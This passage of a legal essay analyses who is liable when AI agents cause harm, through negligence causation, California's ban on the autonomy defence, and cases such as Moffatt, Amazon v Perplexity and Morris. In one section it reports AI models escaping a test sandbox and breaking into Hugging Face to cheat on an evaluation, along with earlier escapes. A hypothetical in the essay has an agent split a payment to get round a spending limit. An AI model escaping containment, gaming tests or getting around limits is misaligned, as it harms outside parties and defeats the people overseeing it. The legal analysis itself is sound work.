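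These features resemble what courts look for in an intervening act. In *Knightley*, the driver who caused the first crash was not liable for the constable's injuries because the police mistakes that followed were not reasonably foreseeable. If an agent's own developers can't predict what it will do, a "reasonable person" is unlikely to predict it either. Yavar Bathaee made this point about AI models in 2018, according to Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), a study of American negligence law and AI agents.

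Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, whose work Abungu also discusses, went further, arguing that an AI system's unforeseeable acts often break the causal link between a person's careless handling of it and the harm. They added that people cannot choose the right precautions against harms nobody can forecast. This argument has some force, because negligence law holds people responsible for the precautions they failed to take.

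The defendants also don't need to show that the agent is a person, since even a natural event such as a storm can break the chain of causation in extreme cases. The Taskforce accepted in its draft that an AI system's learning new behaviour might break the chain too, but thought courts would be slow to find that it had. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, points out that if a court did find this, the company that created the system might not be liable for the harm.

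### An agent is not a person

An agent's lack of legal personality weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. When an adult's free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation, the adult is responsible for that choice. An agent can't bear responsibility, so a break would often leave the victim with nobody to sue. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026) called this a "justice gap" in its reply to the Taskforce's draft. The association agreed with the drafters that an AI model's outputs fit neither of the usual categories of intervening act, natural events and the acts of other people. According to Freshfields, the Taskforce treated autonomous acts in its final statement as closer in substance to human decisions, but saw the same difficulty in finding someone to hold responsible.

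Somebody built the agent, somebody gave it access to a bank account, and both expected to gain from its work. This makes the harm it does different from the damage done by a storm, which nobody causes and which leaves the victim with nobody to sue.

The Taskforce also compared an autonomous AI to a child, as Mandagere explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). A child's acts, even deliberate ones, do not usually break the chain of causation. The comparison is a good one because children's unpredictability is the reason an adult has to take care when giving them something dangerous. It is less useful for working out what to expect from an AI, because most adults have a fair idea of what a seven-year-old might do with matches, but a new AI model can surprise the people who built it.

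Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, avoid the problem of intervening acts. They call AI systems "non-personal agents" and attribute what the systems do to identifiable human principals, the people on whose behalf the systems act. The law already does something similar when a company acts through its staff, or when software makes a contract for a business. If an agent's payment counts as the firm's own, it is not an intervening act that could relieve the firm of responsibility for the loss.

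English law would accept only part of this. Gervais and Nay rely partly on *respondeat superior*, the American rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but the Taskforce ruled out the English equivalent for an AI system's own acts. Attribution also fits some defendants better than others. A firm that runs a payment agent looks like the agent's principal, but the developer that sold it does not.

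A Canadian tribunal has dealt with the simplest form of the autonomy argument. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because passengers had to request it before flying. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that Mr Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

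In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought it should have been obvious that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

*Moffatt* offers little help with an agent that did something nobody could have foreseen, because it was a small claim about a false statement and the result depended on whose statement it was. English courts might not follow it even on chatbots. The Taskforce's draft noted that no English authority treats an AI tool as making statements on someone's behalf, though the drafters thought a court would be more likely to do so if a business had presented the chatbot as its authorised representative.

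### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff "may not assert" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers, operators and users.

The section still allows a defendant to raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". An affirmative defence is a reason why the defendant should not be liable even if the claimant's allegations are true. The defendant can also present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", to show that someone else should bear some or all of the blame.

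These exceptions were not in the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered in June 2025. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed that version because they feared judges would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. The committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify its effect on defences and evidence, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

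The legislature banned the autonomy defence, although the committee knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded with it. The ban stops a developer from telling a jury that the agent acted by itself. The developer can still argue that no careful developer would have foreseen what the agent did, and a good lawyer can easily recast the first argument as the second.

The change of wording should still make some difference. A developer who argues foreseeability has to discuss what its own staff knew, what they tested and what had gone wrong before, and the claimant can challenge all of it. When a jury divides the blame, it presumably can't assign any to the agent, because the statute refers to the fault of a "person or entity" and the agent is neither.

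### The Taskforce's rule

English law reaches a similar position without a statute, if the Taskforce is right. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the key sentence from the Taskforce's final statement, by Lavy and colleagues, which appeared on 7 July 2026. A developer or deployer (the operator, meaning the business that puts the AI to use) is "highly likely" to be liable for harms that an AI causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what the AI can and can't do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have.

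Pinsent Masons take the rule to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode. That makes sense, because fewer people share the blame when an agent needs no human input.

The sentence concerns legal causation and does not impose strict liability. A claimant who relies on negligence still has to prove that someone was careless. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict how the software would go wrong. A court therefore considers foreseeability both when deciding whether the developer took enough care and when deciding whether the agent's act broke the chain of causation.

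On the second question, the defendant would probably have to prove under *Armstead* that the agent's act was of an unforeseeable kind. A developer with poor test records could find that difficult.

### How broadly should a court describe what the agent did?

The problem of description that arose in *Clay* is just as serious for AI agents. As Abungu observes, claimants will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will stress the particular chain of events. The Taskforce's phrase "acts of the kind in question" leaves open which description a court should use.

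A real incident shows how much difference this could make. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped a controlled test environment meant to keep them off the internet and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that the models had done so to cheat on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. According to Fortune (2026), the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass, and OpenAI said that they had not acted with malicious intent.

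Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Suppose that Hugging Face had sued instead, claiming that OpenAI had been careless about keeping the models contained. A court could describe what happened in at least four ways:

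- An AI model did something its developer did not intend.
- An AI model gained unauthorised access to another company's computers.
- An AI model broke into another company because it held the answers to a test.
- Two AI models took these particular steps, in this order, and ended up inside Hugging Face.

Neither the broadest nor the narrowest description of an act is useful for deciding whether it was foreseeable. Everyone who works with AI models knows that they sometimes do unintended things, so under the broadest description every act would be foreseeable and the Taskforce's exception would never apply. Under the narrowest, almost nothing would be foreseeable, because few acts can be predicted in that much detail.

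Unauthorised access is the most sensible description. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computer systems, and it ran the test in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The obvious reason for such a barrier is that a model might otherwise reach a system it should not. OpenAI evidently foresaw that danger, though it may not have foreseen the route or the target. This is close to *Derdiarian*, where the contractor had to guard against cars but did not have to foresee the driver's seizure.

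A working barrier would have kept the models in, whatever they were looking for. Their motive explains only why they went to Hugging Face. It therefore doesn't support the argument OpenAI could make that the break-in was a different kind of event because preventing attacks on outsiders is different from guessing that a model would attack the company holding the test answers.

This suggests choosing the description by asking what precaution was missing and what range of events it would have prevented. If an effective barrier would have stopped a break-in by any route, the exact route should not matter. The route matters a great deal if the only way to prevent the harm was to fix one obscure flaw that no careful engineer would have found. This approach fits *Hughes*, where the injured boy won although nobody would have predicted the explosion. It is harder to reconcile with *Knightley*, where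 the judges examined the whole sequence of mistakes.

American courts have ruled both ways too. Abungu cites a Connecticut decision requiring the injury to be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a railway engine ran around a circular track after one collision and injured a passenger in a second, and the court still treated the injury as foreseeable. But claimants can also lose because the chain of events was too unexpected. Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, two legal scholars Abungu discusses, favour the broader approach for AI. Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm surprised them. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues think it is unclear what courts will do.

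What the defendant knew at the time also matters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents that gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. The day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI had also described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. If OpenAI's staff knew about such behaviour before the break-in, it would be very hard to call the break-in unforeseeable.

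A court must not judge OpenAI by what everyone learned afterwards, but it can consider that knowledge when judging later developers. A developer who ran a similar test in June 2026 might have argued that nothing like this had ever happened, but that argument is no longer available to anyone running one now.

### Should developers benefit from unpredictability they chose?

Abungu gives a different reason for reading foreseeability broadly. On this view, an agent's unpredictability results from its developers' decisions. A developer who builds on a large neural network gains accuracy and accepts that nobody can fully explain the outputs. A developer who uses reinforcement learning specifies what to reward and leaves the model to find ways of earning it. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices", drawing on work by Andrew Selbst and colleagues. In their example, an engineer designing a coffee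 machine treats water and beans as inputs and so chooses to ignore where they come from.

One objection is that the unpredictability is built into the technology. Abungu replies that developers could choose more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees, but reject them because they are less accurate or harder to scale. This reply is weak for agents. Nobody is likely to build a general-purpose agent out of simple decision trees, so the developer must often choose between an unpredictable agent and no agent. The argument is much stronger for autonomy, because a developer decides whether the agent can move money without asking, and could make it ask first without making it much less accurate.

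Another objection is that building models this way can't be careless because the whole industry does it. Abungu answers that American courts have often found that an industry's customs fall short of reasonable care. That is true, but risk alone does not make a common practice careless.

Abungu then looks at the three stages of an American negligence claim at which foreseeability comes up: duty, breach and proximate cause. The proposed reform concerns only duty, because a judge can dismiss a claim at that stage before a jury hears it. American states differ on how to decide it:

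- In states such as Oregon, courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable at this stage. Abungu would leave them alone.
- In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, courts presume a duty but may set it aside for reasons of policy. Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security.
- In states such as New York, courts look closely at the facts of each case. Abungu would have them treat a whole category of harm as foreseeable, namely any personal injury that results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with human intentions).

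Abungu's example is a hospital agent that wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular scheduling error, and the judge might end the case on that ground. Under the proposal, the claim would go ahead, but the jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was a foreseeable enough result.

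The proposal would help some claimants get to trial, but it doesn't settle how broadly to describe the agent's act. The hospital's developer could make the same argument about the scheduling error to the jury when it considers proximate cause. Abungu is content with that, because juries decide after hearing the evidence. The proposal also covers only claims against developers and excludes purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the firm that lost €48,000.

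### When nobody is liable

Some harms from agents may be unforeseeable even on a broad view of foreseeability. Abungu reports Weil's view that some AI failures are relatively predictable but complex alignment failures are much more uncertain, so judges could disagree about whether a given injury was foreseeable. If an agent's act was of an unforeseeable kind, the developer and the operator could both escape liability, and the victim would bear the loss.

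Victims may also lose because they can't prove what happened inside the system. According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce said that "liability gaps" could emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make decisions. But Mandagere sets out several ways courts can deal with missing evidence. If the defendant's own breach made something hard to prove, a court can view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. A court might do this if a developer should have recorded an agent's inputs but didn't. Experts may be able to fill other gaps in the evidence by running experiments on the system.

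Sometimes the difficulty is scientific, and better records would not remove it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd*, the House of Lords held that a claimant need only show that exposure resulting from the defendant's breach had materially increased the risk of injury. The Taskforce suggested that the "black box" nature of AI might lead courts to relax the usual approach to causation similarly. That would be a big step, because courts developed the exception for people with asbestos diseases, and a firm that has lost money to a fraudster is a less sympathetic claimant.

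If nobody was careless, the general English rule is that whoever suffers the loss bears it, unless a contract shifts it to someone else. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the Taskforce thought it unlikely to apply to software that isn't part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing that limit.

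Negligence law has always left some victims without compensation, including the owners of the burnt wharf in *The Wagon Mound*. Agents could make this more common, because they work partly by doing things nobody specified in advance. That is a good argument for strict liability, or at least for compulsory insurance, but a weaker one for calling an act foreseeable when it was not.

### The split payments

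In the invoice case, the agent split the €48,000 into smaller payments. That should not relieve anyone of responsibility, because the limit applied only to single payments and splitting was an obvious way round it. People have long divided payments to stay under a limit, and the Taskforce recognised that AI can find unexpected ways to achieve an objective.

The missing precaution supports the same answer. A limit on the total paid to any new payee would have stopped the agent whether it sent five payments of €9,600 or fifty of €960. The relevant kind of act is therefore paying one payee more than the limit was meant to allow, which anyone setting a payment limit should foresee. This holds even if, as the developer might say, nobody had seen this agent split a payment before, because splitting was only the method the agent used to get around the limit.

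The firm would do no better if a client sued it in California for losing the client's money. It could not argue that the agent had acted by itself, and the argument that splitting was unforeseeable would probably fail. The client would still have to prove that someone at the firm had been careless, for instance in choosing a limit that was so easy to get round.

If the firm sued the developer in England and overcame the rule on purely financial loss, a court might still reduce the firm's damages for contributory negligence. The Taskforce's examples of this, quoted by Pinsent Masons, are a user who ignores instructions and warnings and one who fails to step in when errors first appear.

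The answer would be less clear if the firm's account had been short of money and the agent had taken out a loan in the firm's name to pay the invoice. The developer could plausibly argue that borrowing is a different kind of act from paying the wrong person, and that nobody expects it from a tool for paying invoices. The administrator would have a weaker case after giving the agent full access to the firm's online banking, because access limits are meant to stop an agent from doing things nobody has thought of.

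## Is starting an agent enough to be the cause of what it does?

Starting an AI agent makes a person a "but for" cause of what the agent does next, and under some statutes that person also counts as having done the prohibited act. But starting an agent does not show that anyone was careless. In the invoice case, the owner started the agent and told it to pay the firm's invoices, and that alone is a weak basis for a negligence claim.

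American judges recently had to decide who acts when a user gives an agent a task. The case was about online shopping rather than negligence, and it depended on the meaning of "access".

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes how the agent shops:

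1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.com.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it on the user's computer.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
5. The Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges found the clearest account of this in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group and several others filed in support of Perplexity. But Amazon described the system in much the same way.

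Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products into its store. Perplexity went ahead, and chose not to have the browser announce that an agent was at work. Such an announcement would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

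The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, thought the case was close but sided with Amazon in March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity itself was accessing customers' accounts, with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. On that view, an agent's developer needs permission from both the user and the platform. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) warned that the user's consent may not be enough to make the access lawful. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' accounts until trial, but the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

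### Why the court said the user was the one who accessed Amazon

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the order aside because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They treated the Assistant as a tool, however advanced it is, so it could not be the one accessing Amazon's computers.

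That left Perplexity and the user. The US Supreme Court had said that access means entering a computer system or part of one. The user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges held that this alone did not amount to entering the system.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute against liability. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but its words mean the same thing in a civil claim. If Perplexity's access was illegal, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted to make people criminals for using a browser to shop.

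Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered the store. Amazon answered that Safari only displays pages, while the Assistant moves around the site by itself under the direction of Perplexity's servers. According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested a third comparison at the June hearing, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. He added that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy".

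The key comparison, with *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is stronger than the court's final opinion in the Amazon case allows. The same court had held Power liable for sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Those users had agreed to the messages, much as Comet's users ask it to shop. The judges in the Amazon case made a legitimate but weak distinction by pointing out that the earlier court had assumed Power accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether it was authorised.

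Much therefore seems to depend on where the browser runs. If Perplexity moved it to its own data centre, shoppers might hardly notice, but Perplexity's machines would then contact Amazon's directly, and the court's reasoning would be much harder to apply. Relying on where the browser runs is tolerable in a law about entering computers, but it would be a strange way to decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

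The ruling is least convincing on the Californian statute, which also applies to a person who "causes" a computer "to be accessed". Perplexity's servers send the Assistant navigation instructions, so Perplexity arguably causes the access even if the user is the one who accesses the computer. The judges accepted that the Californian definition might be broader, but said it still concerned the person who accesses or causes access, and that this was the user. They didn't explain why it could not be both the user and Perplexity.

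### What the ruling left open

The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the part of civil law that includes negligence. They also did not decide what would happen if the evidence showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. They noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

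Kieran McCarthy, who had earlier called the trial judge's decision "a shockingly poor effort", wrote in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the appeals court seemed to agree. Amazon asked a larger panel of the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had reviewed the order under the wrong standard and that their ruling might "occupy the field" in an area with few precedents (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

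Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation could matter because the August ruling covers only the facts then before the judges. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse. Muse's users saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

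That message shows a drawback of the August ruling for users. The judges wanted to protect shoppers from prosecution, but they did so partly by holding that shoppers are the ones who access the store. If a shopper's contract with Amazon forbids sending an agent, the shopper is the obvious person to have broken it. Perplexity might still be liable for encouraging the breach, a kind of tort claim the judges left open.

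### Morris and the program that spread too fast

Users of Comet know which store they are sending the agent to. Causation is harder to decide when a program picks its own targets, and the leading case on that is much older than AI agents.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the internet to show how poor its security was. He meant it to spread without drawing attention. The program checked whether each computer already had a copy. If so, it usually stopped, but one time in seven it copied itself anyway, in case somebody had set the computer to report a copy it didn't have. Morris badly underestimated how often the program would check each computer. Copies piled up, and computers around the country crashed or stopped responding. He and a friend sent out instructions for killing the program, but the network was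 so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

Morris was prosecuted under the CFAA, which then made it a crime to access certain computers intentionally and without authorisation, and to cause loss by doing so. He argued that the prosecution also had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, and upheld his conviction.

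Morris never chose the individual computers, and he lost control of the program soon after releasing it. Releasing it was still enough to make him the person who accessed them all. His surprise at the result didn't help him, because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers without permission. The invoice firm's owner had no such intention, so *Morris* is little help in cases where someone starts an agent for an ordinary purpose.

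Congress has since split this part of the CFAA into separate offences. One requires intent to cause damage and another requires recklessness. A third, with a lower maximum sentence, still requires only intentional access that results in damage and loss, so a person in Morris's position could still be convicted without intending any harm.

English law separates the act from the state of mind even more clearly. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the act is causing a computer to perform any function, which plainly includes typing a request to an agent. The offence also requires an intention to secure access to a program or data, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. The intention need not be directed at any particular computer, so someone who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty even if the agent chooses every target.

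Suppose instead that a shopkeeper asks an agent to find out what a rival charges, and the agent guesses a password and copies the rival's price list. The shopkeeper caused a computer to perform a function but did not know about the break-in, so committed no offence under section 1. In the Amazon case, Perplexity argued that any intent the Assistant has should count as the user's. The judges rightly did not adopt that argument, because it would make the shopkeeper a hacker for asking an innocent question. It may be that nobody has committed a crime, since the agent can't commit one either. The rival could still sue for negligence if starting the agent, or building it that way, was careless.

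### Who makes a copy when a machine obeys a button?

American copyright judges have dealt with a similar problem for three decades. A person can directly infringe copyright without knowing it, so a company whose machines constantly make copies has good reason to argue that someone else is making them.

*Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995) began when a former Scientology minister posted parts of the church's copyrighted texts to an online discussion group. Netcom, which provided the internet connection, stored and passed on the messages automatically. The judge held that Netcom had not directly infringed copyright, because direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when someone else merely uses a company's system to make a copy. Lawyers now call this the volitional conduct rule.

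The best-known successful use of the rule was in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*. The cable company Cablevision let customers record television programmes on its central servers rather than on a box at home. When a customer pressed a button on a remote control, Cablevision's equipment made the recording. The appeals court held that the customer made the copy. It distinguished between asking a human employee, who then decides to operate the copying machine, and giving a command directly to a system that carries it out automatically.

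An AI agent isn't quite like Cablevision's recording system or a human employee. Cablevision's customers chose the exact programme they wanted. If a user asks an agent for an illustrated brochure and the agent copies a photographer's picture into it, the user hasn't chosen the picture and may not know that it belongs to anyone. The agent's selection looks more like an employee's decision, but the agent isn't a person whose decisions the law can recognise. The developer's best argument is that nothing would have happened without the user's request, but the same is true when someone asks a human employee to make a copy.

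The judges in *Cablevision* left open the possibility that a company might contribute so much to a copy that it should be directly liable even though someone else made it. The case for such liability is stronger against a developer whose agent decides what to copy than against a company that waits for a customer to press "record".

The US Supreme Court has also refused to treat the user's click as decisive. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), Aereo rented out tiny antennas so that subscribers could watch broadcast television online. Its system did nothing until a subscriber picked a programme. Six of the nine judges still held that Aereo itself "performed" the programmes, largely because it resembled the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover. The three dissenters relied on the volitional conduct rule.

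Even where the rule applies, it determines only who infringed directly. In *Netcom*, the judge left open whether the company was liable for contributing to the minister's infringement after the copyright owners had complained. Similarly, the judges in the Amazon case held that the user accessed the store but did not rule out Perplexity's liability in tort.

### When the company is the one making the statement

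A German court reached the opposite conclusion in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. One summary wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and trading under changing names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The publisher asked the court to bar Google from repeating the claims.

Google's users start the process that produces a summary by typing a search, just as Comet's users start theirs by asking for a product. But LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held on 28 May that the summaries were Google's own content and that Google was directly liable for the false statements in them. Google therefore could not use the protections that European law gives companies that only host or point to what others have written.

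The court gave three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The summaries were newly worded, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave the victims of false summaries without a remedy. The third reason is about policy, and lawyers for injured people in England raised the same worry about a justice gap. The second reason is the strongest, because Google could hardly say that it was only passing on what others had published if no website had made the accusation.

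Google argued that users could check the summaries themselves. The court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check every answer, as Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reported. The court also held that a disclaimer telling users to verify the information did not protect Google, according to ASIS International, which added that Google planned to appeal.

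Another problem with Google's argument is that the harm fell on the publisher, not on the reader who could have checked. A false accusation does damage when people read and believe it, and the publisher could not control whether they clicked the links. Air Canada's similar argument in *Moffatt* was a little better, because the person who could have checked was also the person who lost money.

### One task, several different acts

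A user can count as the one who enters a store through Perplexity's agent, while Google counts as the one who writes the summary that a user's search produces. In both cases a person made a request and a company's servers determined the response, but both results can be right because each law prohibits a different act.

One hypothetical task could involve all of them. A user asks an agent to order office chairs and prepare a page about the supplier for colleagues. The agent logs in to the user's account at the supplier's shop, copies a photograph of a chair, and adds a false claim that the supplier is bankrupt. If the browser runs on the user's own computer, then under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user accessed the shop. It is uncertain who copied the photograph, because the user asked for a page but not for that picture. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the false claim could well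 be the developer's own statement, at least if it appeared in none of the sources the agent read. The user might also be liable for passing it on.

These laws also serve different purposes. American judges read criminal statutes narrowly so that people can know in advance what is a crime, while the Munich court was protecting a business's reputation and did not want to leave it without a remedy. Both rulings concerned temporary orders, and later decisions in either case could reach different conclusions.

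Besides differences in wording, a judge's view of the agent can affect the result. A judge who thinks of it as a shopper's tool will tend to look to the user, and one who thinks of it as a company's service will tend to look to the company. Judge Tung's remark about analogies suggests that the Amazon case could have gone the other way on the same facts. A ruling about who "accesses", "copies" or "states" something is therefore poor evidence of who would be liable in negligence, where none of those words appears.

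### What starting an agent does and doesn't prove

In the invoice case, starting the agent matters to a negligence claim only if a careful owner would not have started this agent on this task. Businesses commonly pay invoices with software, so most owners could easily defend the decision.

Starting the agent is harder to defend if the owner knew more. Restarting it after it had already paid one fraudster would be careless unless something had changed. So would using it to make payments after the developer had warned that it was suitable only for drafting them. In each case, the evidence of carelessness is what the owner knew at the time, and a record of the owner clicking "start" shows only when that was.

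The wording of the task can also be evidence. An owner who tells the agent to pay one invoice to a named account has chosen the payment, and the agent only carries it out. An owner who tells it to "deal with the invoices" has let the agent choose whom to pay. That makes it harder to say that the owner intended any particular payment, but easier to say that they should have arranged checks. An instruction to pay everything by noon and not ask questions would be even worse for the owner.

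In an ordinary case, the developer's argument that the owner broke the chain of causation by starting the agent should fail. Developers sell agents for people to start, so the launch is about as foreseeable as a later act can be. An owner who doesn't know about the flaw also hasn't made an informed choice to run the risk.

The argument is stronger if the owner had read a clear warning that the agent accepts new bank details from emails and started it anyway. The choice would then be free, deliberate and at least partly informed. But the owner still did not want the money to go to a fraudster. A court would probably treat the decision as contributory negligence by the firm and reduce its damages, unless running the agent despite the warning was so reckless that the developer's mistake no longer seemed to matter.

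## When do settings and permissions make the operator the cause?

An operator's choice of settings is a legal cause of harm when a careful operator would have chosen different settings to prevent that kind of harm, and those settings would have prevented the harm. In the invoice case, the administrator chose to give the agent the firm's bank credentials and to limit each payment to €10,000.

Configuration covers everything that determines what an agent can do:

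- standing instructions on how to work
- credentials, such as passwords and digital keys
- tools, meaning the programs and services it can use
- spending limits
- network access
- rules on which actions must wait for a person's approval

Instructions are weaker than other settings and permissions because they are text that the model may not follow. A spending limit or a blocked connection works whatever the model does, provided that another system enforces it. For example, an agent without the bank password can't pay anyone, even if it misreads an email.

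Configuration is often the last point at which a person decides what harm an agent could cause. Once the agent is running, it chooses its own steps, often faster than anyone can follow. Approval and monitoring may still stop a bad action, but the settings determine which actions need a person's approval and which are logged.

### Handing over something dangerous

The law has long held people liable for giving a dangerous thing to someone unfit to use it, which Americans call negligent entrustment. Under section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, people who supply an object are liable for physical harm if they had reason to know that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or something similar. A common example is lending a car to a friend who is obviously drunk. Lending the car is itself careless, and the friend's bad driving doesn't relieve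 the lender of liability, because the risk of bad driving is what made the loan careless.

The doctrine wouldn't directly cover the €48,000, because it concerns physical harm and assumes the recipient is a person. But its reasoning carries over well. The lender's liability depends on what they knew about the particular borrower. An administrator who gives bank credentials to an agent that has already paid one forged invoice resembles the liable lender, while one who gives them to an agent with a long clean record does not.

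Under a related idea in English law, someone who creates a "source of danger" may have to protect others from what a third party does with it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a company could be liable on this basis for developing an AI system without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm it could do if misused. The Taskforce expected such cases to be rare. The English courts have shown some willingness to extend the idea. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal found it at least arguable that a shipbroker had created a source of danger by selling a ship for scrap. The broker knew the ship would probably go to Bangladesh, where working practices in the breaking yards were dangerous.

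The broker gave up control of the ship when it was sold, but an operator keeps control of the agent's credentials and can withdraw them at any time. This makes it harder to argue that the danger had passed to someone else.

### What did the person behind the software know?

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, is the best-known case on whose knowledge counts when software acts alone. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices based on other traders' orders. The software's designer, Maxime Boonen, gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders.

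In April 2017 the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's own orders, and orders dwindled. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price of about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

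Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. That defence required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, or at least to have had good reason to know. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the trial judge looked at what Mr Boonen knew when he wrote the program. On appeal, the majority also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract, because someone might discover a mistake later and leave the software running to profit from it. They found that Mr Boonen had foreseen an empty order book but not the "perfect storm" that followed, and Quoine lost on the contract claim.

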